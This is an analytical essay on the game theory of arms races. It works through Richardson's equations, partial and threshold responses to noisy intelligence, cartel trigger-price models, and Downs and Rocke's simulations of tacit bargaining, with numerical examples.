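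A tournament ranking is weak evidence for two states in an arms race because it is based on a program's average score against dozens of opponents, including the points it wins from weak ones. A state faces the same rival every year, and it needs to know how often the two will fall into conflict by accident and whether the rival could profit from the state's tolerance. Calculations for a single pair are a more direct way to answer those questions.

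### Arms as a quantity

In all these games a state either arms or holds back, but real governments choose how much to build and can answer ten new missiles with five. The equations of Lewis Richardson, a British scientist, treat arms as a quantity. Each state's forces grow in response to the rival's forces and shrink under the burden of its own. Let x and y be the forces of two similar states. Then

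dx/dt = ry − fx + g and dy/dt = rx − fy + g.

Here r measures how strongly a state reacts to its rival, f ("fatigue") how strongly the cost of its own forces holds it back, and g its underlying hostility. Each state's forces level off at g/(f − r) units, where the pressure to build equals fatigue. With f = 1 and g = 1, that level is 2 units if r = 0.5 and 10 units if r = 0.9. If r is 1 or more, there is no such level and the race goes on indefinitely. When the two states have different coefficients, the race is stable if the product of the fatigue coefficients exceeds the product of the reaction coefficients.

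Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, find that even an arms race that meets Richardson's condition becomes unstable if states react too slowly. The critical delay is a third of what Hill had earlier calculated. For two identical states, it is π/(2(f + r)). If f is 1 per year and r is 0.5 per year, the critical delay is a little over one year. Beyond that, the states overshoot and correct in ever larger swings. Faria and Martynyuk infer that past some reaction time, peace is impossible even if both sides want it.

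Their result depends on which reactions are late. In their equations, a state's reaction to the burden of its own forces is delayed as much as its reaction to its rival's forces. This makes sense if the delay comes from budgets and factory construction, which slow both cuts and increases. It makes less sense for a detection lag, since a government knows the size of its own forces. If only the reaction to the rival is late, the race settles down for any delay as long as r is less than f. Slow intelligence therefore does not by itself make a stable Richardson race unstable, though it causes other problems. Brito and Intriligator (1974), in *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*, also found a stable equilibrium in a model where weapons had uncertain effectiveness and took effect with a lag.

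### Answering a fraction of what it sees

Richardson's states see each other accurately, if sometimes late. To find out what errors do, suppose that each year a state answers with a fraction k of the buildup it thinks it sees. Let x and y now stand for the two states' excess forces, meaning whatever they have beyond the level each would keep if it saw no buildup at all. A's estimate of B's excess is y + b + e, where b is a constant bias and e is a random error with average zero and variance σ². Next year A's excess is

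k(y + b + e),

and B follows the same rule.

If average forces settle down, both states have the same average excess m, this year and next. The random errors average out, so m = k(m + b), which gives

m = kb/(1 − k).

The variance follows in the same way. A's excess next year varies because B's excess varies and because A's estimate has a random error, and the rule multiplies both by k. Multiplying a quantity by k multiplies its variance by k², so the variance v satisfies v = k²(v + σ²), or

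v = k²σ²/(1 − k²).

The table uses a small bias of 0.2 units and random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Its last column shows how far ahead a determined rival stays if it builds 2 extra units, whatever the other state does.

| Fraction answered (k) | Average excess of each state | Typical swing around the average (standard deviation) | Rival's lead after building 2 extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
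| 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 1.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 1.13 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.06 | 0.2 |
| 1 | grows by 0.2 a year | grows without limit | 0 |

Each mistake sets off a chain of responses. If A wrongly believes B has built one extra unit, A builds k units, B responds with k², A with k³, and so on, for a total of k/(1 − k), so one imagined unit leads to one real unit when k = 0.5 and nine when k = 0.9. At k = 1 the responses never shrink, much as two tit-for-tat players keep retaliating after a false alarm. Full matching therefore turns even a slight bias into an endless race. Without bias, average forces would stay level, but random errors would still accumulate and move both states further from where they started.

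One state can keep the race bounded on its own by matching less of its rival's buildup. If A matches a fraction k₁ of B's buildup and B matches a fraction k₂ of A's, an error returns to the state that made it multiplied by k₁k₂, so the race stays bounded as long as that product is below 1. This is Richardson's condition in a different form. With the same bias of 0.2, if B matches in full and A matches half, A's average excess is 0.4 and B's is 0.6. A stays slightly behind in exchange for this stability. Churchill's offer in 1912 to build two ships for every extra German one set Britain's fraction at 2. A race on those terms would have stayed bounded only if Germany had answered each extra British ship with less than half a ship of its own.

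The calculation is based on the optimistic assumption that a state can cut its forces as easily as it built them when it sees its rival's forces fall. In practice, weapons last for decades and have constituencies that resist cutting them. If forces can rise but not fall, a state adds weapons when it overestimates its rival but removes none when it underestimates it, so even purely random errors increase both states' forces.

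### When a rival's lead is tolerable

A rival that builds c extra units regardless of how the other side reacts keeps a lead of (1 − k)c. Fearon's model of arming offers a way to judge whether a state can live with that lead. In the model's simplest version, an attacker wins if it has at least M times as many weapons as the defender. A state is safe for now if its rival could not reach that ratio with one more period of building, before the state could respond.

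Suppose both states start with F units and the rival adds c. The state that answers a fraction k then has F + kc units against the rival's F + c. If the rival could add j more before the state reacts, the state is safe as long as

F + c + j < M(F + kc).

Suppose each side starts with 20 units, the rival adds 10, and the state matches half of that addition. The rival then has 30 units and the state has 25. If the rival needs 1.5 times the state's force to win, it needs 37.5 units, so the state can tolerate the rival's lead as long as the rival cannot secretly add 7.5 or more. If each side had started with 10 units, the same lead of 5 would be far more dangerous, because a secret addition of 2.5 would be enough for the rival to win.

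Partial matching is safe against a buildup of any size if k is at least 1/M and the rival could not have won by a secret addition at the start. If attackers need a three-to-one advantage, answering a third of each buildup is enough. If they need only 1.5 to one, the state must answer two-thirds, which approaches the range where the earlier table shows bias becoming expensive. As M nears 1, any lead can win a war, so the state must match each buildup in full. States in this position have to react to every error in their estimates, even though they are the ones most harmed by doing so.

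Strong defenses also let both states stop arming sooner. In Fearon's model, they stop at the smallest whole number of units above 1/(M − 1), which is one unit each when M = 3 and three units each when M = 1.5. At M = 1 they never stop. A state that has fallen behind has reason to respond more sharply as the danger point approaches. At M = 1.5, a state with 4 units facing a rival with 5 is safe today but would lose if the rival reached 6 unanswered. When building is cheap or governments are patient, the lagging state in Fearon's model is almost certain to build. A constant k is therefore suitable, at best, only when the rival's lead is well short of the danger point. Downs and Rocke's preference for cautious reciprocity also raises the question of what the rival wants.

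### Arming less because the rival will respond

Responding to a rival's buildup can transmit errors or limit the rival's lead, but it can also discourage the rival from building. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (1987), in *Perfect equilibrium in a model of competitive arms accumulation*, found that states arm less when they can observe each other's weapons than when they cannot.

Their model has a market economy in the West and a planned one in the East. Each government cares about its people's consumption and leisure and about security, which depends on the gap between its own weapons and its rival's. Buying weapons reduces consumption and leisure, and the weapons wear out. Each side wants a lead but values each further increase in it less. If the two governments could make a binding agreement, they would stop buying weapons and let their stocks wear out. Without one, both keep buying, and since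 they are alike, neither ends up ahead.

When neither government can see the other's stock, each commits at the start to a schedule of purchases and takes its rival's schedule as given. It therefore expects an extra missile to add to its security without prompting the rival to buy more. When both can see, each knows that an extra missile will widen the gap its rival observes and that the rival will buy more in response. This response cancels part of the benefit, so each government buys fewer. The saving comes only from each government expecting its rival to act in its own interest, because van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw exclude strategies that rely on threats or on memory of past conduct.

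The size of the saving depends on how strongly the rival reacts. Suppose states would buy no weapons if they did not want a lead. Let i be the yearly rate at which they discount the future, d the rate at which weapons wear out, and s the extra yearly purchases a state makes for each unit by which its rival is ahead. In the model, the stock with monitoring is then (i + d)/(i + d + s) times the stock without it. If i and d are both 0.05 and s is 0.1, states that can monitor each other hold half as many weapons as states that cannot. Governments cannot simply choose a larger s, because in the model it follows from what they want. If each added unit of lead is worth as much as the last, s is zero and monitoring makes no difference. Monitoring also makes no difference if neither side wants a lead, because neither then buys weapons.

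The purchasing rule has the same form as Richardson's equations, and van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw present it as a foundation for them, since governments that choose what is best for themselves end up behaving like Richardson's, which react automatically. The reaction coefficient is s and the fatigue coefficient is s + d. As long as weapons wear out, the fatigue coefficient is larger, so the race is stable. In the numerical example, each state eventually matches s/(s + d), or two-thirds, of a lasting buildup by its rival.

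In van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's model, states that monitor each other's weapons stocks do so without error. If each state instead overestimated its rival's stock by b units, but still responded to each unit it saw with two-thirds of a unit of its own, each side's stock would grow by 2b units. Suppose each state would hold 10 units without monitoring and 5 with accurate monitoring. A bias of 0.2 units would then raise the 5 to 5.4, and monitoring would stop reducing stocks only if the bias reached 2.5 units.

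## Responding only above a threshold

A state that matches a fraction of each buildup it sees still reacts to every error in its estimates. Under a threshold response, the state ignores any estimate below a set level. If an estimate exceeds that level, it arms for a fixed number of years, N, and then returns to restraint. A higher threshold leaves more cheating unanswered, so N must be large enough to deter cheating.

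### Cartels that see only a price

The rule comes from the economics of cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies firms that restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm knows its own output but not the others', and they all see the same market price. A low price may mean that one firm overproduced or only that customers bought less. The firms therefore settle on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then restrict output again. The punishment falls on every firm because the price doesn't show who overproduced.

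With suitable settings no firm overproduces, because the extra profit is not worth the added risk of a price war. Slumps in demand still set off price wars. If the chance of such a false alarm is p in each period of restraint and each price war lasts N periods, the firms restrict output 1/(1 + Np) of the time. In Green and Porter's example, p is 2.5 percent a week and price wars last ten weeks, so the cartel restricts output 80 percent of the time and has about one price war a year. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American railroads in the 1880s.

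In this model, recurring price wars hold a cartel together, although many economists had read them as evidence that it kept falling apart. By the same reasoning, a few years of arming between two rivals need not mean that either broke their tacit agreement.

*Dynamic Tariffs with Asymmetric Information* (Riezman 1990) applies the model to governments instead of firms. Two countries prefer low tariffs but can secretly protect their industries, for example by combining a subsidy with a tax. Each watches the volume of imports, and a fall below a set level starts a period of high tariffs, so tariff wars recur even though neither country cheats.

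Weapons are harder to undo than tariffs, so after a punishment the two sides can return to restraint only by scrapping the new weapons or by both accepting a higher level of arms. The calculations below are based on the first, more favorable case.

### Setting the threshold and the punishment

In the earlier example, a state that arms adds 2 units and estimates have a standard deviation of 1. To match the cartel case, both states now see one published estimate of the total forces they have added. Raising the threshold from 1 unit to 2 cuts false alarms from 15.9 percent to 2.3 percent, but it raises the share of real buildups that the estimate misses from 15.9 percent to 50 percent.

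Let p be the chance of a false alarm and D the chance that the estimate crosses the threshold when one state arms. Each state gets 3 in a year of restraint and 1 in a year of punishment. Let v be a state's average payoff, counting later years at the discount factor δ. A punishment costs v − 1 in each of its N years, so

v = 3 − pS(v − 1), where S = δ + δ² + … + δᴺ,

and this gives v = 1 + 2/(1 + pS).

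Arming in a year of restraint brings 5 instead of 3. It also raises the chance of punishment from p to D. A state has no reason to cheat if the gain is no larger than the discounted rise in expected punishment:

2 ≤ (D − p) × S × (v − 1).

Substituting for v reduces this to S ≥ 1/(D − 2p). S must therefore be at least 1.91 at a threshold of 1 and at least 2.20 at a threshold of 2. With δ = 0.95, two years of punishment give S = 1.85 and three years give 2.71, so three years is the shortest punishment that deters at either threshold. The average payoff, however, is 2.40 at the lower threshold and 2.88 at the higher one. The next table repeats the calculation for other thresholds.

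| Threshold (units) | False alarms | Missed buildups | Shortest punishment that deters (years) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 4 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 3 | 2.40 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 2 | 2.78 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50.0% | 3 | 2.88 |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 69.1% | 4 | 2.96 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 84.1% | 9 | 2.98 |

A low threshold does badly even as a deterrent. At a threshold of 0.5, the estimate catches 93 percent of buildups, but a state that holds back is still punished nearly a third of the time, so it has less to lose by cheating.

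Plain tit-for-tat's long-run average of 2.25 overstates its disadvantage against the threshold rule, because the two set-ups differ. With the same discount factor and a start from restraint, tit-for-tat averages 2.37 at the 16 percent error rate, almost the same as the threshold rule's 2.40. The tit-for-tat players also had two estimates that could go wrong, one of each state, instead of a single joint one. If the threshold rule also has to use two published estimates, and an alarm from either starts a punishment, deterrence at a threshold of 1 takes five years of punishment and the average drops to 1.89, well below tit-for-tat. At a threshold of 2, the average is still 2.78.

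So the advantage comes from the high threshold, but adding that threshold to tit-for-tat is not enough. Two tit-for-tat states that ignored estimates below 2 units would average 2.95 in the long run if both kept to the rule. But a patient rival would break it, because arming every other year would average 3.20, against 2.93 for steady restraint. Retaliation that lasts one year and comes only half the time is too weak to deter this. A longer punishment makes up for the buildups that go undetected.

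### Rare alarms and very long punishments

Judging by the table, a state might want to keep raising the threshold. At about 3.6 units, it would detect only one buildup in eighteen, and deterrence would take more than sixty years of punishment, which is nearly the same as arming forever. The average payoff would be 2.99. Above that threshold, even permanent arming fails to deter.

Porter similarly found that cartels often do best to make the punishment permanent, according to a 1992 survey by the economist David Pearce quoted in *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2010). In *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (1986), Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti dropped the assumption of a fixed punishment period and looked for the best symmetric arrangement of any kind. The best arrangement needs only two levels of output and two ranges of prices. After each period of full cooperation,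 the firms either start afresh or go straight to the worst outcome they can sustain. Pearce explains that milder punishments triggered by a wider range of prices do worse because the wider range is a less reliable way to distinguish good behavior from bad. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti extended this all-or-nothing result to a broad class of repeated games in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1990).

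The advice to react almost never and then without limit assumes that errors are normally distributed, so that an estimate of 3.6 units is almost impossible unless somebody has armed. For arms races this assumption is fragile, because intelligence agencies sometimes make gross mistakes. Suppose one estimate in a hundred is so wrong that it crosses any threshold, whatever the states have done. The average payoff is then 2.84 at a threshold of 2, 2.87 at 2.5, 2.85 at 3 and 2.69 at 3.5. Raising the threshold past about 2.5 removes few more false alarms, and each remaining one sets off a longer punishment.

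Better evidence helps more than raising the threshold. If the states average four independent estimates, the rates of false alarms and missed buildups at a threshold of 1 both fall to 2.3 percent. Two years of punishment are then enough, and the average payoff is 2.92. This is a reason not to judge each piece of information as it arrives. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) separates the effects of lower interest rates, shorter periods between decisions and faster reporting, which are equivalent only when monitoring is perfect. In the extreme case studied in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz), two firms selling identical goods receive noisy news continuously, and their ability to react to it at once makes collusion impossible.

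### Punishing a rival that held back

In equilibrium both states follow the rule, and both know it. So when an estimate crosses the threshold, each can infer that the other has not cheated and that the estimate is wrong, but both still arm for three years.

Green and Porter give two reasons why this is rational. First, once the punishment has begun, each side expects the other to arm, so holding back alone would leave it worse off. Second, every alarm is false when both sides follow the rule, so if they ignored alarms they knew to be false, they would ignore all of them, and either side could then cheat without being punished.

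The first reason holds only if the two governments don't talk. At a threshold of 2, calling off a three-year punishment at the outset is worth about 5.4 to each state, more than twice what a state gains by cheating once. Both would want to cancel it, and a rival that expected this would not fear the punishment. Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti, in *Renegotiation and Symmetry in Repeated Games*, start from the premise that players who can communicate will renegotiate as events unfold. Rival governments usually can communicate, so a hotline that helps them clear up false alarms also weakens the threat that deters cheating.

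Real governments are never certain that a rival is following the rule, and a government that suspects cheating will find it easier to start the punishment. It may also find it harder to stop after three years, because the rule requires it to return to restraint without new evidence that the rival can be trusted.

### Buildup in small steps

So far a rival either adds 2 units or adds nothing. A rival that can choose the amount will look for one that is unlikely to trigger punishment. Suppose the rival's gain and the harm to the other side are both proportional to the number of units added. Against a threshold of 2 and a three-year punishment, a rival that adds three-quarters of a unit every year triggers punishment only 10.6 percent of the time. Its average payoff is 3.14, compared with 2.88 for holding back, so the rule that deters a large buildup makes this smaller one worthwhile. The restrained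 state's average payoff falls to 1.68.

Green and Porter's condition covers this problem because their firms can choose any level of output. It requires that even the smallest increase in output raise the expected loss from punishment by as much as it raises profit. In the arms example, applying this condition lengthens the punishment at a threshold of 1 from three years to four and lowers the average payoff to 2.28. At a threshold of 2, the punishment has to last 19 years and the average payoff is 2.58. At 2.5, no punishment is long enough. The highest average payoff from any combination of threshold and punishment length is about 2.6, so a high threshold no longer allows near-perfect restraint once rivals can cheat a little at a time.

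The states could instead permit some building. Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, showed that the best cartel of this type generally produces more than would maximize its members' joint profit, and that its output never falls, and may rise, as demand becomes more erratic. Members give up some profit in normal times to have fewer and shorter price wars, since a firm already producing more has less to gain by cheating. For two rivals, that would mean tolerating a modest yearly buildup by each side, and a larger one where intelligence is poor.

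The states could also apply the threshold to a rival's total additions since a fixed date instead of to each year's additions. A rival that adds half a unit a year will have added 4 units after eight years, and an estimate of that total has a 98 percent chance of exceeding a threshold of 2. The states would need to agree on the starting date and how to count replacements for old weapons.

The choice of what to measure matters as much as the choice of threshold. In Riezman's model, countries lost all cooperation when they watched the terms of trade, the relative price of their exports, instead of imports. Each country's tariffs push that price in its own favor, so the rule has to punish movements in both directions. A small hidden tariff then makes punishment for a movement in one direction more likely and punishment for a movement in the other less likely by about the same amount, so the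 country runs almost no extra risk. Arms rivals would have the same problem if they watched the gap between their forces. If they punish whenever the estimated gap exceeds 2 units either way, adding 0.2 units raises the chance of punishment by 0.4 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points if they watch the total.

*Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2022) models this kind of encroachment. One of its examples is China's gradual construction on disputed islands in the South China Sea. In the model, a claimant takes some share of a prize. The other side sees only a noisy signal of how much was taken, and must either accept or start a conflict that leaves both with nothing. The claimant can also take more than the whole prize, which makes accepting worse than fighting for the other side.

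If the two sides meet only once, and the signal is informative enough for any claim to succeed, the claimant takes exactly the whole prize. The responder is then indifferent between accepting and fighting, and accepts only when the signal is below a cutoff. If it always accepted, the claimant would take more, so conflict sometimes occurs even though each side knows precisely what the other wants. With normally distributed errors, Wolitzky's formula implies that the responder accepts about 70 percent of the time if the standard deviation of the error is half the prize, and 38 percent if it equals the prize. Both sides would be better off if the claimant took slightly less and could prove it. Saying so without proof changes nothing, because a claimant that had taken everything would say the same.

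Repetition helps if both sides see the signal. The claimant can then keep to a smaller share because a signal above the cutoff may lead to lasting conflict. Wolitzky also penalizes the responder with conflict if it lets such a signal pass. Without that penalty, a responder getting a decent share would always prefer to overlook the violation. He compares the cutoff to the tripwires and plate glass windows that Schelling thought essential to deterrence.

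If conflict cannot be stopped once it starts, though, it is certain in the long run, whatever equilibrium strategies the two sides follow. With a 2.3 percent chance of a false alarm each year, for example, the first comes after 44 years on average. A threshold response with a fixed end date avoids this, provided both governments can return to how they acted before.

### Announced and secret thresholds

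A state might hope to stop a rival from arming in small steps by keeping its threshold secret. If observation were perfect and the rival knew the threshold was 1 unit, it could add 0.9 units every year without triggering a response. A rival that did not know the threshold would have to leave a margin below its best estimate.

When estimates are noisy, a rival that adds 0.9 units already risks punishment under a known threshold, because it cannot tell what the estimate will show. Hiding the threshold then has the same effect as making the estimate less accurate. Suppose a state draws a new secret threshold each year, averaging 2 units with a standard deviation of 1. A restrained rival faces punishment 7.9 percent of the time instead of 2.3 percent, deterring the full 2-unit buildup takes four years of punishment instead of three, and the average payoff drops from 2.88 to 2.57. A fixed secret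 threshold does less harm, but the rival can find it by probing.

Secrecy also prevents the two sides from starting and ending a punishment together. Green and Porter thought it logically possible for firms to arrive at a trigger price tacitly, but they assumed an explicit agreement because the scheme is complicated and needs close coordination. Rivals with no treaty would have to agree, without saying so, on the threshold, the length of the punishment and what counts as an estimate. A round number or an old treaty limit might serve as Schelling's conspicuous point for the threshold, but a conspicuous length for the punishment is harder to think of.

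Announcing the threshold has a drawback, since it may reveal how well the state can observe its rival. An announcement is most useful when the rival can also see the estimate of what it is building, because the rival then knows when the state is bound to act.

### When the two sides see different estimates

Green and Porter required all firms to observe the same price. Most intelligence is private, so suppose each state relies on its own secret estimates of what the other is building, with a threshold of 2 and a three-year punishment. A gets a false alarm in year 1 and arms in years 2 to 4. B has an even chance of noticing each year, so there is a seven in eight chance that it notices during those three years and begins a punishment of its own. If B notices in year 2, it arms in years 3 to 5. A returns to restraint in year 5 while B is still arming, and has an even chance of noticing and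 starting another punishment.

Despite these overlapping punishments, two states that follow the rule average 2.78, the same as they would get if both estimates were public. But private estimates give each state a reason to break the rule. If estimates were public, a state that ignored an alarm would hold back alone, because its rival would already have switched to arming. When the estimate is private, the rival doesn't know there has been an alarm. A state that never reacts to its own alarms, while its rival still follows the rule, therefore avoids starting these exchanges and averages 2.83 instead of 2.78. Once the rival realizes this, it gains by arming every year.

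Wolitzky reaches a harsher result in his own model. If only the responder sees the signals, it can never hold the claimant to less than the whole prize. A responder getting a worthwhile share would accept regardless of the signal, and the claimant, knowing this, would take more. Patient players can still make conflict rare, but only by letting the claimant have everything. The result covers strategies that depend only on what both sides have seen and the responder's latest signal. Wolitzky leaves open whether more elaborate strategies could deter the claimant, but suspects that any that did would be too complicated to be realistic.

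He advises a state hoping to deter to commit to publishing what it detects. Governments and firms that suffer cyberattacks often keep quiet about them, partly to avoid having to decide on a response. Harrington and Skrzypacz, in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, describe another solution, which real cartels have used. The firms in their model cannot see one another's prices or sales, so they report their sales and make payments to one another based on those reports. Under certain conditions, each firm does best by reporting truthfully. Rival states can exchange figures too, but a state that has armed too much has no customary way to pay its rivals for it.

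## Choosing a response when the rival's motives are unknown

Forgiving an apparent buildup helps a state if its rival wants restraint, but harms it if the rival will arm whatever happens. A state therefore needs some view of which rival it faces before it can choose a rule for responding. Downs and colleagues compared tacit bargaining with unilateral action and negotiation in 1985. Downs and Rocke then simulated an arms race in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* (1987) to see which tacit strategy suits each belief about the rival.

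### A race already under way

In the simulation, each state decides every turn how much to raise or lower its stock of weapons. A state benefits from having more weapons relative to its rival, but the cost of an increase grows with the square of its size, because Downs and Rocke thought industry and the political system would struggle with very large increases. A separate formula covers reductions. The benefit coefficient is 6 in the base case and 3 in a low-benefit case. In any given turn, the same increase is best for a state whatever its rival does, and both states start at that rate.

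Payoffs simpler than theirs show what this starting point implies. Suppose each unit of lead is worth 4 to a state, counted once when it adds the unit, and adding u units in a year costs u². A state's own additions are then worth 4u − u², which is highest at 2 units, so both states add 2 units a year. Compared with continuing at that rate, a state gains 4 for each unit its rival cuts from its yearly additions and loses the square of its own cut. If both stop building, each is better off by 4 a year. If only one stops, it is worse off by 4 and its rival is better off by 8. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which each state can also choose any amount between stopping and adding 2 units.

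Two states that only copy each other would stay in this race forever, since each sees only buildup to copy. To end the race, one of them has to make a cooperative gesture first, and how the other responds will depend on what kind of state it is.

### Three kinds of rival

Downs and Rocke gave the rival, B, one of three strategies. Two of these are reciprocity, in which B fully matches the last increase or cut by the other state, A, and Deadlock, in which B repeats its own last increase no matter what A does. A state with deadlock preferences would follow Deadlock, but so might a frightened state that had given up on restraint. A's mistrust is the probability it assigns to B following Deadlock.

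Under cautious reciprocity, B checks whether A has been reciprocating by comparing A's latest increase with B's own increase one turn earlier, which A would have copied if it were playing tit-for-tat. If A built at least that much, B matches A's increase, but never builds faster than its individually best rate. If A built less, B moves only halfway from its own last increase toward A's.

In the example, if A stops building, a cautious B adds 1 unit the next year, then 0.5, then 0.25. If A resumes adding 2 units, B returns to 2 in a single step. Cautious reciprocity therefore follows cuts slowly and increases quickly. Molander's generous tit-for-tat does the reverse, because it fully matches restraint but does not respond to some buildups.

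### Finding the best strategy for each belief

Downs and Rocke ran each of A's seven strategies against each of B's three in four environments: the base case and three variations on it. In each environment, A's expected payoff from a strategy is the average of its three results, weighted by how likely A thinks each kind of rival is.

The next table does the same for four strategies in the simplified example. It shows A's total gain or loss compared with continuing the race, with perfect observation and a discount factor of 0.95. In the last two strategies, A waits two years because B cannot respond to a cut in year 1 until year 2.

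| A's strategy | B reciprocates | B builds regardless | B is cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep adding 2 units a year | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop building for good | 72.0 | −80.0 | 64.8 |
| Stop for two years, then resume unless B has cut | 72.0 | −7.8 | 64.8 |
| Add 1 unit a year for two years, then stop if B has cut and otherwise resume | 70.4 | −2.0 | 63.6 |

Stopping for good is never better than stopping on trial, so A can rule it out without knowing anything about B. A full stop on trial is the better trial if A's mistrust is below about 0.2, and a half cut on trial is better from there up to about 0.97. A should keep building at the old rate only if its mistrust is higher than that.

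Downs and Rocke displayed such comparisons as a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty that B follows one strategy, and each point inside stands for a mixture of probabilities. They marked the area where each of A's strategies has the highest expected payoff. Straight lines separate these areas because expected payoffs are weighted averages. In the example, the line between the two trials runs from a mistrust of 0.21, where A has ruled out a cautious rival, to 0.17, where it has ruled out a fully reciprocating one. A government can use the triangle without exact probabilities if it knows roughly which area its beliefs fall in.

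The half cut is best in about 65 percent of the example's triangle, but that share matters only if governments are equally likely to hold any belief. A government with a mistrust of 0.1 should choose the full stop. The map also doesn't show how much better the best strategy is than the others. If A gives probabilities of 0.6 to reciprocity, 0.1 to continued buildup and 0.3 to caution, the full stop is worth 61.9 and the half cut 61.1. With a difference that small, A could reasonably choose on other grounds, such as which is easier to defend at home.

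### How large the opening gesture should be

Downs and Rocke estimated A's payoff with no gesture and with gestures of various sizes, and plotted the proportional change. Suppose that in the example A cuts its yearly additions by G units, keeps the cut if B follows, and abandons it after two years if B does not. A gains 76G − 20G² in total if B reciprocates and loses 1.95G² if B builds regardless.

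For small cuts, the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. With a cut of 0.1 units, A gains 7.4 if B reciprocates and loses 0.02 if B does not. So unless A is certain that B will not reciprocate, some cut is small enough to be worth making. If A considers only these two rivals, the best cut is 1.9 units when its mistrust is 0.1, 1.7 when it is 0.5 and 1.0 when it is 0.9. Even a rather suspicious government should therefore offer a large cut, provided that it can reverse the cut quickly.

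Garwin's plan for a temporary cut has a similar form. It would have required a greater sacrifice than the example suggests, because burying silos and moving submarines is expensive and because Garwin proposed cutting usable forces, not just new construction.

### What bias does to a gesture

A very small gesture is worth making only if the rival notices it. Downs and Rocke gave the states in their simulation a perceptual bias, citing psychological research on egocentric bias, the tendency to give oneself more credit than others do. A state with this bias remembers what it gave up by showing restraint and gives less weight to what its rival gave up. They report that a bias larger than the one they chose "makes tacit bargaining almost impossible".

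In the example, suppose B reciprocates but overestimates A's yearly additions by half a unit, and never adds more than 2 units itself. If A cuts by half a unit or less, B sees no cut. If A cuts by 1 unit, B sees a cut of half a unit and matches that. Cuts below about 0.6 units now leave A worse off even though B is willing to reciprocate, and the gain from stopping completely falls from 72 to 34.

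At a bias of 1 unit, no gesture leaves A better off. If A stops building, B cuts by 1 unit, which is worth 4 a year to A and exactly offsets what A loses from its own cut. A is also worse off in the first year, before B has responded. A would therefore do better to continue the race, even though B's motives have not changed and A would be right to believe that B wants restraint.

When B is biased, A therefore has more reason to choose large gestures and ones that are hard to misread, such as Garwin's 20 meters of earth over the silos. A could also try to correct B's estimate by opening its own factories to inspection, if that wouldn't expose weapons it wants to keep secret.

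### What the starting point hides

Downs and Rocke acknowledge that substantial deterioration could not occur in their simulation, because both states were already building at the rate that was individually best for them. Under some strategies that rely on punishment, a state can build above that rate, but it harms itself by doing so. They add that starting from a lower rate would have strengthened their conclusions but made the results harder to present.

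This is plausible for the harm from bias. Suppose two states in the example have both stopped building, each matches the other in full, and each overestimates the other's building by half a unit. They build 0.5 units the next year, then 1, then 1.5, and return to 2 in the fourth year. They have then lost a peace worth 4 a year to each. If they begin in a race instead, their bias appears to do much less damage, because they have no restraint to lose.

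A lower starting rate would make opening gestures less attractive, though. A state building at its individually best rate loses almost nothing from a small cut, because the last bit of building is worth barely more than it costs. If both states were adding only 1 unit a year, A would lose 1.25 a year from a further cut of half a unit, instead of 0.25. No gesture of any size would then be worthwhile if mistrust were above about 0.9. States that have already achieved some restraint thus have more reason to hesitate before cutting further than states in an all-out race.

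The starting point also determines how dangerous the unresponsive rival is. This rival repeats its own last increase, so it would never build anything if it started from zero. For the simulation to show how restraint breaks down, it would need a different hostile rival, one that begins arming while the other side holds back.

### Changing one condition at a time

Downs and Rocke varied three parameters, each with two values, which makes eight possible combinations. They ran only the base case and three variations that each changed one parameter, because they thought readers would struggle to grasp eight charts at once. The four missing combinations include every one in which two conditions are unfavorable together.

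Such combinations matter in the simplified example. Halving the value of a lead from 4 to 2 also halves the best rate of building, from 2 units a year to 1. If estimates are accurate and A scales its cuts in proportion, every gain and loss falls to a quarter, so the ranking of A's strategies stays the same. A bias of 0.4 units on its own reduces A's yearly gain from lasting restraint by 40 percent, from 4 to 2.4. But when the value of a lead is also halved, the same bias reduces the gain by 80 percent, from 1 to 0.2. Testing each change separately would make the lower value look harmless and the bias moderately serious, and would not reveal this larger loss.

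### Rivals that choose their own strategies

For questions about motives, the most serious limitation is that B's strategy is fixed in advance. The best increase in any turn is the same whatever the other side does, so the payoffs for a single turn give B no reason to react to A, and B reacts only because its assigned strategy requires it. A rival that planned ahead might reciprocate to keep A's restraint going, but it might also pretend to reciprocate.

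Suppose B has deadlock preferences because it loses three times as much as A from making any given cut. If both sides stopped building, B would be worse off by 4 a year. Suppose also that A uses the half cut from the table. If B matches this cut once, it loses 3. A then stops building altogether and B resumes its buildup, which gains B 8 one year later, worth 7.6 at the time of the cut. B therefore imitates a peaceful state, which the unresponsive rival in the simulation never does.

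Imitation harms A only slightly if A notices the renewed buildup after a year. A loses 1.8 in total, slightly less than the 2.0 it loses to a rival that never responds, because it benefits from B's cut while the cut lasts. If A is reassured and takes three years to notice, its loss rises to 8.4.

To discourage imitation, A must ask B for a larger cut. With a one-year delay, B gains nothing by imitating if the cut it has to match is at least 1.6 units. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy states can reassure each other in equilibrium if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The example meets this condition because a peaceful B loses much less by making the same cut. The losses from a gesture therefore help deter imitation, which they cannot do when strategies are fixed. In the simulation, a gesture with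 small losses reveals the rival's type as well as one with large losses, provided B can see it. Conclusions in favor of small or gradual gestures are thus the most likely to change once rivals can imitate each other.

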